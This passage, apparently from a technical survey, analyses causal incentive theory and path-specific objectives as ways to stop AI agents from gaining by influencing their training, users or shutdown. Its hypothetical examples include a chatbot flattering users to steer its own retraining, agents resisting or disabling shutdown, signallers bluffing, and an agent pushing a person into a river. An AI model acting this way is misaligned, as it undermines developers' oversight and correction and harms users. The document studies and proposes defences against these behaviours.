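The choice of $d$ can matter, though. Suppose the developer cuts the immediate reward for flattery from 0.8 to 0.5, so that both replies total 1.5 and both are optimal. An assistant that answers plainly would get only 1.4 with the parameters that follow flattery, and one that flatters would get only 1.0 with the parameters that follow a plain reply. Each assistant's total therefore depends on its parameters, but no single $d$ shows this for both. If $d$ is the plain reply, for example, nothing changes for an assistant that already answers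 plainly. Requiring the same $d$ for all optimal policies would therefore miss the incentive. The 2020 wording avoids this by letting $d$ vary with the policy, and the calculations below follow it.

### Reading the incentive off a graph

By the main theorem about ICIs, a CID with one decision $D$ permits an ICI on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from $D$ through $X$ to a utility node. Checking this condition requires only the graph, not the functions. The path can end at $X$, so utility nodes can have ICIs.

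The "only if" half is the claim that there is no incentive without such a path. Suppose there is no such path. Then either the path from $D$ to $X$ or the path from $X$ to a utility is missing, or both are, because joining the two would give a path through $X$.

1. Suppose no path runs from $D$ to $X$. Changing the decision then never changes $X$, so $X_d(\varepsilon) = X(\varepsilon)$ for every setting $\varepsilon$ of the noise. Forcing $X$ to take the value it already has changes nothing, and so $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}(\varepsilon)$.
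2. Suppose no path runs from $X$ to any utility. Forcing $X$ to take any value at all then leaves every utility as it was. This includes the value $X_d(\varepsilon)$, so again $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}(\varepsilon)$.

The utilities are equal for every setting of the noise, so their averages are equal in every context, and there is no ICI.

This argument doesn't depend on the policy being optimal or on which functions connect the variables. A developer who finds no path can therefore conclude that no policy, even a badly trained system's, gains or loses utility through $X$.

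The "if" half is much weaker, because it guarantees only that when a path exists, at least one model with that graph has the incentive. The proof constructs such a model. Each variable on a path from $D$ through $X$ to a utility $U$ copies the one before, and every other variable is 0. The agent can choose 0 or 1, and $U$ equals its choice, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1. If $X$ instead took the value it would have had after a choice of 0, the utility would fall from 1 to 0, so there is an ICI on $X$.

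A real system with the same graph may have no such incentive. If strict and lenient parameters both earned 0.5 with every user, the graph would still have a path from the reply through the parameters to the later reward, but replacing the parameters would not change that reward.

Nobody has established how often a path comes with an incentive. We do know that when a graph allows two variables to be statistically dependent, they are dependent in almost every model with that graph. Carey suggests a similar argument might work for incentives but does not prove it.

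### Arrows in the training pipeline

The full diagram of the chatbot's training has four training nodes between the first reply and the later reward: the logged conversation $L_1$, the user's feedback $F_1$, the reward model $M_2$ and the next parameters $\Theta_2$. Suppose the objective is the sum of the two rewards, $R_1 + R_2$, and the developer scores the later reply with the new reward model, which adds the arrow $M_2 \to R_2$. All four nodes then lie on paths from the reply to the later reward, so the graph permits an ICI on each. Removing arrows changes this:

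| Change to the diagram | $L_1$ | $F_1$ | $M_2$ | $\Theta_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remove $F_1 \to M_2$ | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Remove $M_2 \to \Theta_2$ | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Remove $M_2 \to \Theta_2$ and $M_2 \to R_2$ | No | No | No | No |
| End the objective at $R_1$ | No | No | No | No |

Removing the arrow from feedback to the reward model could represent a developer who ignores users' clicks and pays annotators to judge logged conversations instead. The chatbot then has nothing to gain from a user's rating. But its replies still enter the log, through which they can affect the reward model and the parameters. A developer who wants to remove the incentive on the parameters has to cut every path through them, not just the most obvious one, which runs through user ratings.

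Removing the arrow from the reward model to the chatbot's parameters corresponds to freezing the chatbot while continuing to update the reward model. The chatbot can no longer affect its own parameters, but it could still gain by influencing the reward model to give it higher scores.

If the objective ends at $R_1$, all four incentives disappear, even though every arrow in the pipeline remains. The reply still affects the log, the ratings and the next version. But the first reward is settled before the later training has any effect, and no arrow runs backwards in time, so none of the four nodes has a path to a utility.

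This depends on where the immediate reward comes from. If $R_1$ is the user's rating, the diagram has an arrow from $F_1$ to $R_1$, and the graph permits an ICI on feedback even under the short objective. The chatbot then has a reason to please the rater but none to steer its later training. The paths through the training nodes return if a developer retrains the chatbot every hour but scores it on a whole day's conversations, because training in the morning can then affect rewards in the afternoon.

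### Variables an agent cannot reach

Decision analysts had an older concept for variables that an agent would benefit from controlling. A variable $X$ has positive *value of control* if the agent could get more expected utility by choosing the function that determines $X$, along with its own policy. Let $B(g)$ be the highest expected utility that any policy achieves when a function $g$ determines $X$. With $f^X$ as the actual function, the condition is

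$$\max_g B(g) > B(f^X),$$

where $g$ can be any function that takes the same inputs as $f^X$. The condition does not require that the agent has any means of affecting $X$. Someone watering a lawn would benefit from controlling the weather, but turning on a sprinkler does not change it.

Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper defined an "intervention incentive" as positive value of control. Carey and colleagues replaced this concept with the ICI because, they argued, it overstates what drives an agent's behaviour. Under the 2019 definition, for instance, every chess program has an intervention incentive on the other player resigning at once, whether or not any of its moves could cause this.

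A graph permits positive value of control on $X$ if a directed path from $X$ to a utility remains after the analyst deletes any information links that an optimal policy can ignore. $X$ need not be downstream of the decision, as it must be for an ICI. In the recommender example, the opinions a user held before seeing any posts pass the test for value of control because they affect clicks. They fail the test for an ICI because the posts come too late to change them. Similarly, a chatbot's present parameters affect its next version and so its later reward, but a reply cannot change the parameters that produced it.

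Every graph that permits an ICI on a variable also permits positive value of control on it, because a path from $D$ through $X$ to a utility contains a path from $X$ to that utility. In a model with particular numbers, however, an ICI can exist without any value of control. The assistant's later parameters are an example. If the assistant could choose them directly, its four options would be:

| First reply | Strict parameters | Lenient parameters |
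|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Flattering | 1.3 | 1.8 |

The best of these is 1.8, which the assistant already gets by flattering and letting training proceed. Controlling its parameters directly would add nothing, so the value of control is zero. An auditor who looked only for things the assistant would gain by controlling would overlook its parameters, because training already produces the ones it would choose.

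### Incentives and intentions

Saying that the assistant flatters *in order to* change the parameters is a claim about its reasons, which an ICI on the parameters does not establish. Researchers have defined intention separately. In 2018, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a definition based on whether an agent would still prefer its action if some of the action's effects were guaranteed anyway.

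Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) develop this idea in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for it, were that outcome guaranteed. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

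The definition also covers the steps of a plan. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that, to fetch coffee, obtains beans, operates an espresso machine and resists being switched off. The robot intends each step because it would skip any step that was certain to happen anyway.

Carey restates this type of intention as a comparison between the chosen policy $\pi^*$ and a worse policy $\pi'$, and adds a second type:

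- *Additive intent* gives the worse policy some of the better policy's effects. The agent intends to influence the variables in a set $\mathbf{Z}$ if $\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\mathcal{U}_{\mathbf{Z}_{\pi^*}}] \geq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}]$ and no smaller part of $\mathbf{Z}$ would be enough.
- *Subtractive intent* takes some effects away from the better policy. The agent intends to influence the variables in $\mathbf{Z}$ if $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{\mathbf{Z}_{\pi'}}] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\mathcal{U}]$ and, again, no smaller part would be enough.

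Both types of intent apply to the flattering assistant. The test for additive intent starts with the plain reply, which earns 1.5, and adds effects of flattery until the total is at least flattery's 1.8. Adding only the lenient parameters gives 1.4, adding only the flattered user gives 1.5, and adding both gives $1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0$. The assistant therefore intends to influence both its parameters and the conversation, as parts of one plan. The test for subtractive intent starts with flattery and removes only the lenient parameters. The total falls to 1.3, below the plain reply's 1.5, so the parameters alone are enough to show intent.

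Carey proves that a graph permits either type of intent on a variable under exactly the same condition as an ICI, and Ward and colleagues prove the same for their own definition. But a variable can have an ICI without being intended. Suppose the later reward is 0.5 with strict parameters and 0.6 with lenient ones, whatever the conversation has been like. The plain reply now earns $1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5$ and flattery earns $0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4$, so the assistant answers plainly. If it could do so and still get lenient parameters, it would earn 1.6. This differs from 1.5, so there is an ICI on the parameters. But the assistant answers plainly for the higher immediate reward, not in order to become strict, so neither type of intent applies to the parameters. The ICI shows that the assistant would use its influence over them if doing so meant giving up less immediate reward.

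Intention also depends on what an agent believes. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend to kill the pedestrian, because he did not know who it was. An analyst studying intention therefore uses a model of the agent's beliefs, whereas an ICI is a property of the actual system. A chatbot whose replies shape its successor can have an ICI on its successor's parameters without representing that connection. It then does not intend to influence them, although training may still have favoured replies that do.

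Ward and colleagues also define intention in terms of behaviour alone, for cases where nobody can inspect an agent's beliefs. They prove that this definition agrees with the belief-based one if the agent behaves optimally across changes to its surroundings and adapts only to gain utility. An outsider studying a chatbot would need some reason to believe that both conditions hold.

### Strength, structure and optimality

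The graph shows whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is. Even with exact numbers, strength is hard to define when several effects interact. In the original example, the assistant loses 0.5 if its influence on its parameters is undone and 0.6 if its influence on the conversation is undone. It loses only 0.5 if both are undone, because lenient parameters do badly with a user who has not been flattered. So the gain can't be divided between the parameters and the conversation in a way that fits these figures.

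One effect can also mask another. Suppose the later reward is 1.0 if the user has been flattered or the parameters are lenient, and 0.5 otherwise. Flattery still earns 1.8 in total. If only the parameters are reset, the user is still flattered, and if only the conversation is reset, the parameters are still lenient, so the total stays the same in both cases. Neither has an ICI by itself, but resetting both lowers the total to 1.3. Carey's extension of the definition to sets of variables covers this case. A set can have an ICI if any of its members lies on a path from the decision to a utility.

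Dawid's objection about headaches and aspirin also applies to measuring strength in a real system, because the formula combines a world where the assistant flattered with one where it answered plainly. Carey notes that only a few studies have tried to use these concepts in practical experiments.

The analyst also needs to know the causal structure. Carey points out that the graphical test is most useful when the analyst knows enough to draw the graph but lacks plentiful experimental data, which might let them measure the harmful behaviour directly. Some situations also have no fixed graph, because what affects what depends on earlier events.

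The theorem covers one decision, but an incentive at that decision can depend on the policies for other decisions, as with the recommender's posts on Monday and Tuesday. Carey shows that the graphical test can still rule out incentives. If an analyst treats all the other decisions as chance events and finds no path through a variable, then no choice of policies for those decisions creates an ICI on that variable.

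That result assumes that the other policies stay fixed while the analyst considers changes to the world, but Everitt and colleagues warn that policies do adapt. For example, an opponent who learns that an agent has better information may play more cautiously. In the chatbot's diagram, the path through $\Theta_2$ represents this kind of adaptation.

A more troubling problem is that the answer can depend on which part of a system the analyst treats as the agent. Carey illustrates this with Q-learning, crediting the example to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A Q-learner estimates how much reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the whole system is the agent and the reward is its utility, the next state of the world lies on a path from action to reward, so the graph permits an ICI on that state. If the analyst instead treats the part that picks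 actions as the agent and the estimate as its utility, there is no ICI on the next state, because the estimate depends only on the present state and the action. The machine is the same in both cases and may be just as well adapted to changing the world for reward.

The same thing could happen with a chatbot. Suppose a developer scores each reply immediately, using a reward model that has learned to predict how much reward the user's later conversations will bring. The chatbot's objective ends with that score, so a diagram of the objective has no path through later training. But if flattery leads to lenient parameters and higher rewards, the reward model may have learned to score flattery highly. The chatbot would then behave as though it were steering its own training. The analyst would have to include the reward model's training in the analysis to find the incentive.

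An ICI also describes all optimal policies, while training may produce only one of them or none. Suppose the assistant had a third option, asking a clarifying question, which earned 1.8 regardless of the next parameters. The ICI on the parameters would disappear because one optimal policy would no longer depend on them, but training could still produce the assistant that flatters.

We cannot tell from an instrumental control incentive (ICI) which of several optimal policies an agent will follow. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that earns a utility of 1 whenever the user watches what it shows. The user will watch anything addictive, and will also watch a comedy or a drama that suits their taste. Catering to the user's taste and showing addictive videos are therefore both optimal, and both policies have the same ICI on whether the user watches.

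Finally, a variable without an ICI may change along with one that has an ICI. Carey and colleagues caution that the lack of an incentive means little in practice if another variable can act as a proxy. A chatbot might have no incentive to influence a user's opinions but a strong incentive to influence their mood. If the replies that improve the user's mood also change their opinions, the chatbot may choose much the same replies as one with an incentive to change opinions.

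## Objectives that leave out chosen causal paths

A developer who finds that a chatbot gains by influencing its next version could stop training on users' ratings. That removes the path of influence, but it also prevents the next version from learning from the ratings. The developer could instead keep the training pipeline and change the score, counting each reply's effects along some paths of the diagram and ignoring its effects along others, such as the path through the later parameters. This requires a definition of "the effect along some paths", which Pearl had worked out years earlier for medicine and law.

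### Switching off a path

In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2001) considers a drug that gives some patients headaches. These patients tend to take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. The manufacturer is thinking of removing the side effect and wants to know whether the drug would still be effective.

To answer this, the manufacturer needs to know what would happen if each patient took the drug along with however much aspirin that patient would have taken without the drug. Giving everyone the same dose of aspirin would not show this, because people also take aspirin for reasons unrelated to the drug and would go on doing so. The difference can be large. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug helps that patient only in combination with aspirin. The drug works if a doctor fixes the aspirin at a normal dose, but it does nothing if the patient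 takes as much aspirin as they would have without the drug, which is none.

The calculation is a nested counterfactual, like the earlier one for the recommender. It works when the unwanted path runs through a node that the analyst can hold at its default value. Often this isn't possible. In another of Pearl's examples, $X$ affects $Z$ and $W$, $Z$ affects $W$ and $Y$, and $W$ affects $Y$. The analyst wants only the effect along $X \to Z \to W \to Y$. Both $Z$ and $W$ have to change to transmit that effect, so the analyst can't hold either fixed. But $Z$ also affects $Y$ directly, and the analyst wants to exclude that effect.

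Pearl solves this by switching off arrows instead of fixing nodes. An arrow that stays on carries the new value of the node it leaves, while a switched-off arrow carries the value that node would have had under the default choice. One node can therefore pass on two values at once. Here $Z$ passes its new value to $W$ and its default value to $Y$.

For example, suppose $Z = X$, $W = X + Z$ and $Y = 10Z + W$, and $X$ changes from a default of 0 to 1. Normally $Z$ becomes 1, $W$ becomes 2 and $Y$ rises from 0 to 12. To isolate the chosen path $X \to Z \to W \to Y$, we compute $W$ from the default $X$ and the new $Z$, which gives $0 + 1 = 1$. We then compute $Y$ from the default $Z$ and this $W$. The result is $10 \cdot 0 + 1 = 1$, so the chosen path alone raises $Y$ by 1, compared with 12 when all paths are included.

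In general, let $G'$ be the graph that contains only the permitted arrows. Pearl replaces the function of each node $V$ with

$$\bar{f}^V = f^V\big(\mathbf{pa}^V(G'),\ \overline{\mathbf{pa}}^V,\ \varepsilon^V\big),$$

where $\mathbf{pa}^V(G')$ are the current values of the parents with a permitted arrow to $V$, and $\overline{\mathbf{pa}}^V$ are the default values of the parents whose arrows the analyst has cut. The noise is the same in both worlds. The path-specific effect of a choice is its total effect, compared with the default, in this modified model.

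### Ignoring one channel

Pearl used path-specific effects to describe how things work. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed something similar as a goal for an agent in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, and credited the idea to the machine learning researcher Chris Olah. The agent's action $A$ affects both $B$ and $C$, and the agent should maximise the utility of $C$ while ignoring any effect that $A$ has on $C$ through $B$. For instance, $C$ could be the agent's reward and $B$ the source code of the program that computes it. An agent with this goal has no reason to rewrite the code so that it gives higher rewards.

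Taylor's default is the agent's own behaviour. Let $d$ be the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions, and let $d'$ be some alternative. The alternative scores

$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}[U(C)], \quad A \sim d,\ A' \sim d',\ B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\ C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B)).$$

An action drawn from $d$ determines $B$, and a separate action drawn from $d'$ determines everything else. The agent's behaviour $d$ is optimal if no alternative $d'$ scores higher while actions drawn from $d$ still determine $B$.

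Taylor illustrates this with a machine that makes paperclips and has a shutdown button, where $B$ is whether anyone presses the button. It has four options:

| Action | Leads to a press? | Utility if pressed | Utility if not pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | No | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 5 | 0 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 0 | 10 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No | 0 | 9 |

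An ordinary maximiser destroys the button and scores 9. Taylor's agent treats the probability of a press as fixed, so no single action is optimal. If it always makes 10 paperclips, someone always presses the button, and shutting down would then score higher. If it always shuts down, nobody presses the button, and making paperclips would score higher. The only optimal behaviour is to do each half the time. At a 50% chance of a press, making paperclips and shutting down each have an expected score of 5, compared with 4.5 for destroying the button and 2.5 for pressing it.

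The agent therefore leaves the button alone, as intended. But its actual utility is always 0, because it shuts down only when nobody presses the button and makes paperclips only when somebody does.

In a comment on the post, a reader pointed out another problem. Suppose the agent can see a coin flip that decides whether someone will press the button. It should prepare for a press when the coin lands heads. Under Taylor's formula it ignores the coin, because the formula draws $B$ independently of the rest of the world, including the coin. Pearl's construction avoids this by keeping the noise the same in both worlds, so the coin the agent sees still decides the press.

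*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) studies causal indifference, a version of Taylor's method for shutdown instructions. The agent plans for one world in which an intervention sets the instruction to "continue" and another in which an intervention sets it to "stop", and adds up its scores in the two. Its early actions can't change how much each world counts, so it gains nothing from influencing the instruction. It still prepares to obey a shutdown instruction, for example by not building other programs that would keep running after it shuts down. But the objective gives it no reason to keep the human well informed, and a badly informed human may give the wrong instruction.

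### Delicate and robust state

Taylor's proposal mostly concerns a single decision and one channel. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) extend the idea to agents that act repeatedly in a world where the things they should try to influence interact with the things they shouldn't. They divide the state of the world into a *delicate* part, $Z$, and a *robust* part, $S$.

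State is delicate if it is both hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Farquhar and colleagues give five reasons why a reward may be hard to write:

- *Not ordered.* There may be no ethical ranking of the possible values, or it may be wrong to build one into a machine. Users' political views are an example.
- *Vague.* A ranking may exist, but the designers may not be able to write it down reliably.
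- *Unenforceable.* If the delicate state is the physical device that computes the reward, an agent that tampers with it may also remove the penalty for tampering.
- *Illegal.* A trading system could easily receive a reward for moving a share price, but deliberately moving the price may be market manipulation.
- *Structural.* The designers may want a division of labour. Judges, for instance, may have to apply the law as it stands without considering the political consequences.

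A chatbot's later parameters are delicate for at least two of these reasons. The developer could add a penalty for lenience to the reward model, but the chatbot's replies help train that model, so the penalty might not last. The developer also presumably wants to decide what the next version is like rather than let the present version decide.

In all five cases, leaving the delicate state out of the reward function is not enough to stop the agent from gaining by changing it. In the worked example, none of the assistant's rewards include a term for lenience, yet the assistant gains from becoming lenient. To remove that gain, the developer has to address the causal path from lenience to reward, not just the reward itself.

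### The objective and its proof

At each time step $t$, the diagram used by Farquhar and colleagues has a delicate state $Z_t$, a robust state $S_t$, an action $A_t$ and a reward $R_t$. Both kinds of state can affect each other at the next step, the action can affect both, and the agent can observe both. To score one action, the developer needs three things: a graph $G'$ of permitted arrows, a policy $\pi$ that the agent expects to follow later, and a default action $\bar{a}$. The path-specific objective (PSO) scores an action $a$ by its path-specific effect on total utility:

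$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar{a}}_{\pi,a}(\varepsilon) = \mathrm{SE}_{G'}(a, \bar{a};\ \mathcal{U}, \varepsilon).$$

To protect the delicate state $Z$, the developer cuts every arrow into it from present and later actions. The developer also cuts the arrows from the robust state $S$ to $Z$, because an action could otherwise affect $Z$ through $S$. The arrows out of $Z$ stay, so a recommender, for example, can still take a user's preferences into account, and its rewards can still depend on them.

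Proposition 1 in the paper has two parts. There is no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state in the cut graph, and the PSO amounts to the ordinary return with the delicate state replaced by its default values. The proof goes as follows:

1. In the cut graph, no arrow leads from the present action, or from anything it affects, into a later delicate state. With no path from the action to $Z$, the graphical test for ICIs rules out an incentive on $Z$.
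2. The next delicate state receives the default action through the cut arrow, whatever the agent really does, so it takes its default value. The delicate state after that depends on this one and on other inputs that also arrive at their default values. The same holds at every later step, so the whole sequence is $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar{a}}$, the values the delicate state would have had under the default action.
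3. All the other variables respond to the real action $a$, but wherever they depend on the delicate state, they receive $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar{a}}$. The total utility is therefore $\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar{a}},a}(\varepsilon)$.
4. The path-specific effect is this utility minus the utility of the default action. The amount subtracted is the same for every $a$, so it makes no difference to which action scores best.

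The developer can therefore train the agent as usual if something supplies default values for the delicate state, though some defaults are more useful than others. Farquhar and colleagues run this calculation in simulation because experiments generally can't measure path-specific effects over several steps.

#### Why the cut graph is the one to read

The cuts exist only in the calculation of the score. In the real world, ratings still change parameters and posts still change opinions, so a diagram of it has a path from the action through the delicate state to utility. Under the graphical test, that path means an incentive is possible.

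That conclusion would be correct for an agent that maximises its actual utility. But the definition of an ICI refers to optimal policies, and a policy is optimal only with respect to some model. A PSO-trained agent's policy is optimal in the modified model, where the agent gains nothing by changing the delicate state. So the cut graph is the right one for working out what the agent's training gives it a reason to do. Farquhar and colleagues say such an agent does not intend to influence the delicate state, and the definitions of intention that require a path through a variable imply the same. *MONA* (2025) later applied the same test to the graph of a training method that removes an agent's incentive to control later states.

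One could reasonably use the diagram of the real world instead. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) defines incentives to influence people by how the environment actually works, regardless of what the agent could take into account during training. Under this definition, effects that Everitt and colleagues would class as accidental side effects can count as incentivized. This more cautious definition makes sense for someone worried about the people affected, since a user whose opinions have shifted may not care whether the system had a reason to shift them.

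The two approaches can give different results for the same system. If the recommender from the first example has a PSO with opinions as the delicate state and apolitical posts as the default, political posts score 4 clicks instead of 6, because clicks that come from changed opinions no longer count. But apolitical posts score only 3, so the recommender still shows political posts, and half its users still end up with strong opinions. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a PSO agent may systematically affect the delicate state in this way, so the method is safe only if the delicate state can withstand unintended influence.

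### The flattering assistant with a plain default

In the assistant example, the PSO does change the choice. Suppose the next version's parameters, $\Theta_2$, are the delicate state, a plain reply is the default, and we cut the arrow from the user's rating to $\Theta_2$. The calculation then gives the next version the strict parameters that follow a plain reply, whatever the assistant says first.

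| First reply | Actual total | PSO total |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | $1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5$ | $1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5$ |
| Flattering | $0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8$ | $0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3$ |

Flattery still produces a flattered user in this calculation, because the arrow from the first reply to the later conversation is intact. But strict parameters earn the same reward from every user, so flattery no longer recovers the 0.2 it loses at the start, and the assistant answers plainly. The user gives a lukewarm rating, the developer trains on it as before, and the next version is strict.

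Flattery's total effect relative to a plain reply is $1.8 - 1.5 = 0.3$, but its effect along the permitted paths is only $1.3 - 1.5 = -0.2$. The PSO leaves out the difference, which is the 0.5 from the ICI test.

Path-specific effects do not always add up to the total effect. If we start from the plain reply and let only the parameters change, the total falls from 1.5 to 1.4, an effect of −0.1, because leniency is worth less with a user who expects plain answers. Adding this to the −0.2 gives −0.3, but the total effect is +0.3. Pearl shows that the effects add up in general only if one measures the indirect part in reverse, by starting from the new choice and undoing it, as the ICI does. In linear models the direction makes no difference.

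A developer could also have got the plain reply by ending the objective at the first reward, but this would remove all reasons to think ahead, including good ones. Suppose the assistant could ask the user for a missing detail, which earns only 0.9 now but lets even a strict version earn 0.8 later. An assistant that maximizes only the first reward would not ask. The PSO counts the later benefit because it comes through the conversation and not through the parameters, so asking scores $0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7$, more than either of the other replies.

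### The ice cream and the river

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the method with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent can take a long path or a short one beside a river, but a person is standing on the short path. The agent can barge the person into the water. The delicate state in this example is the person's position.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
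|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, end | Reward 1, end |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, end |
| Barge | Person falls in, reward 0 | No further effect |

A standard agent barges and then takes the short path, earning 10. Farquhar and colleagues calculate the PSO agent's score with the person's position held at its current value. While the person is on the short path, taking it scores nothing in this calculation, even if the agent has barged. The agent therefore takes the long path and earns 1.

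The agent calculates from the current situation, so if the person is already in the river, it takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues show this by giving the agent a 10% chance of acting randomly at each step. Occasionally it pushes the person into the river by accident, then deliberately takes the short path, and its average reward rises to 1.43. Refusing the short path would not help the person, though taking it may seem callous, and an agent that ignored changes in its surroundings would be less useful.

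In this example the designers could penalise barging, and the researchers use such a penalty to evaluate the agents. With 11 points deducted for each push, the standard agent scores −1, the PSO agent 1, and the fallible PSO agent 0.9. The PSO agent does well on this measure without having been trained on it, which matters because the method is meant for cases where nobody can write the penalty.

In the PSO calculation, barging and then taking the long path also earns $0 + 1 = 1$, the same as taking the long path straight away, so the agent is indifferent between them. Barging is strictly worse only if there is some small penalty for delay, such as discounting later rewards. Without one, an agent that broke the tie by barging would push the person into the river, find them there at the next step, and take the short path for 10.

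### No reason to change it, no reason to keep it

An impact penalty gives the agent a reason not to disturb something the designers have chosen to protect. They compare how that thing turns out with how it would have turned out by default, and deduct points for the difference. For example, *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes a penalty for making states harder to reach than they would have been if the agent had done nothing.

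Ward, Everitt and colleagues write in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* that impact measures "try not to influence", while path-specific objectives "don't try to influence". In the diagram, an impact penalty is a new utility node with an arrow from the protected variable. This creates a path from the agent's decision through that variable to utility, so the graph permits an instrumental control incentive on a variable the designers wanted the agent to leave alone. For example, a recommender penalized for changes to users' preferences might try to stop users from developing new interests.

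If the person by the river decides to swim, an agent that loses points whenever the person's position changes has a reason to hold them back. An agent that loses points only for departures from what would have happened without it has a reason to make sure they swim, while a PSO agent has no incentive to influence whether they do.

The difference could be serious for an agent that affects its own training. A chatbot that lost points for any change in its parameters would have a reason to resist retraining, including retraining its developer wanted. A penalty of 0.6 on lenience would also stop the assistant from flattering, because flattery would then score 1.2. But if other users' ratings were about to make the next version lenient, the penalty would give the assistant a reason to counteract them. With the PSO, the assistant would gain nothing from pushing its parameters in either direction.

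Penalties can also discourage an agent from acting at all. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) discusses environments in which every action changes the details of what follows, so that a comparison with inaction penalises all actions heavily. The problem is worse for agents that predict consequences well, because they foresee more differences. Designers can reduce the penalty's weight until the agent acts again, but the penalty may then no longer prevent the harmful side effects.

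Still, a PSO targets only deliberate influence, while a penalty reduces influence of every kind. Ward, Everitt and colleagues note that PSOs do not help against feedback loops such as echo chambers, and that adding an impact measure to deal with these would bring back some of the bad incentives.

### When influence is the whole task

Cutting a path removes its good uses along with its bad ones. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested this in two small games in which one player sends a signal and the other responds. They deleted the arrow from the signal to the other player's decision, replaced that decision with one that doesn't depend on the signal, and trained the signaller in the modified game.

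In their war game, the signaller is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise. It gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The other player attacks only if the signaller retreats. Without a safeguard, a weak signaller learns to bluff by defending, for 2 points. With the arrow cut, defending can't prevent an attack during training, so a weak signaller learns to retreat for the 1 point. In the real game, the other player then attacks it, but it has not deceived anyone.

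In the other game, the signaller sees a number from 0 to 2, and the other player bets on what it is, knowing only the signal. The signaller usually gains from a correct bet, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong one. All of its points depend on the other player's bet, so when Sahbane and colleagues cut the arrow, every signal scored the same and the agent didn't learn anything, including to signal truthfully.

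They compared this with *shielding*, which leaves the arrow in place and blocks particular policies. Training starts from a policy known to be honest and replaces it only with a better one that passes a test for deception. In both games, shielding found the best honest policy. But the test requires a precise definition of deception and has to check every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games. Using the PSO required only knowing which arrow to cut.

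## Choosing which paths to cut and what to compare with

The signalling games had only a few variables, so it was easy to find the arrow to cut. A developer training a chatbot on a path-specific objective (PSO) would have to draw a much larger graph and decide which arrows to cut. The developer would also need a baseline (the default action, policy or state used to fill in the values on the cut paths) and a way to estimate those values.

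### Drawing the graph

The developer knows the training pipeline, but the rest of the graph is harder to work out. Farquhar and colleagues list finding the graph among the obstacles to using PSOs, because it is often unclear how to divide a real situation into variables.

If ChatGPT's memory records that a user hates being corrected, later replies to that user may let mistakes pass, just as if training had made the assistant lenient. A developer who treats the memory as part of the conversation and protects only the parameters would cut the path through training but not the one through memory.

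Overlooking a variable like this does more harm than overlooking an arrow into a protected variable. The PSO calculation gives the later parameters a default value that the assistant can't change by any route, including routes the developer never drew. But the assistant can still gain through an unprotected variable, such as the reward model that scores later replies.

Choosing what to cut is harder when good and bad influence pass through the same variable. Suppose the assistant can show its working, which lowers its immediate reward by 0.1 but lets the user spot errors and rate the reply accurately. Training on the accurate rating improves the next version, which earns 0.3 more. This benefit and the benefit of flattery both depend on the path from the rating to the parameters. Cutting that path removes the credit for both, so the assistant stops showing its working, even though the developer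 still trains on the ratings.

A finer graph might separate how well the user understands the reply from how flattered the user feels. The developer could draw a node for each, with an arrow from each to the rating, and cut only the arrow from flattery. But the log contains a single click, so the developer would have to estimate how much each contributed to it.

### Which influence is legitimate

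Even a perfect graph doesn't show which influences are acceptable. In an example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob normally rates the theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who rates them at +100. He reverts to normal if the system leaves him alone. If a system maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them and plans more than two steps ahead, it will show him the theories despite the first −100, then keep showing them so that he stays a believer.

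Most people would object to this, but the paper notes that the influence can seem desirable in a different story. Bob might dread physiotherapy, for instance, and be glad of it once he has started. Both stories have the same graph and numbers, so somebody has to make a moral judgement about which changes in Bob are acceptable. The purpose of a tutoring or therapy system may be to change the user.

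One of the paper's proposals is meant to avoid this judgement by permitting a policy only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would like it at least as much as inaction. Bob's two selves disagree so strongly that the proposal permits only inaction. The paper compares eight objectives for people whose preferences can change, and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful.

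A chatbot's influence on its successor requires the same judgement. A user who marks down flattery because they want a blunter assistant is using ratings as intended. If the assistant had persuaded the user to do this, people would disagree about whether the ratings were still being used as intended, even if the next version turned out better. Farquhar and colleagues also consider what to protect a complicated ethical decision.

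### Policy, state and fixed-state baselines

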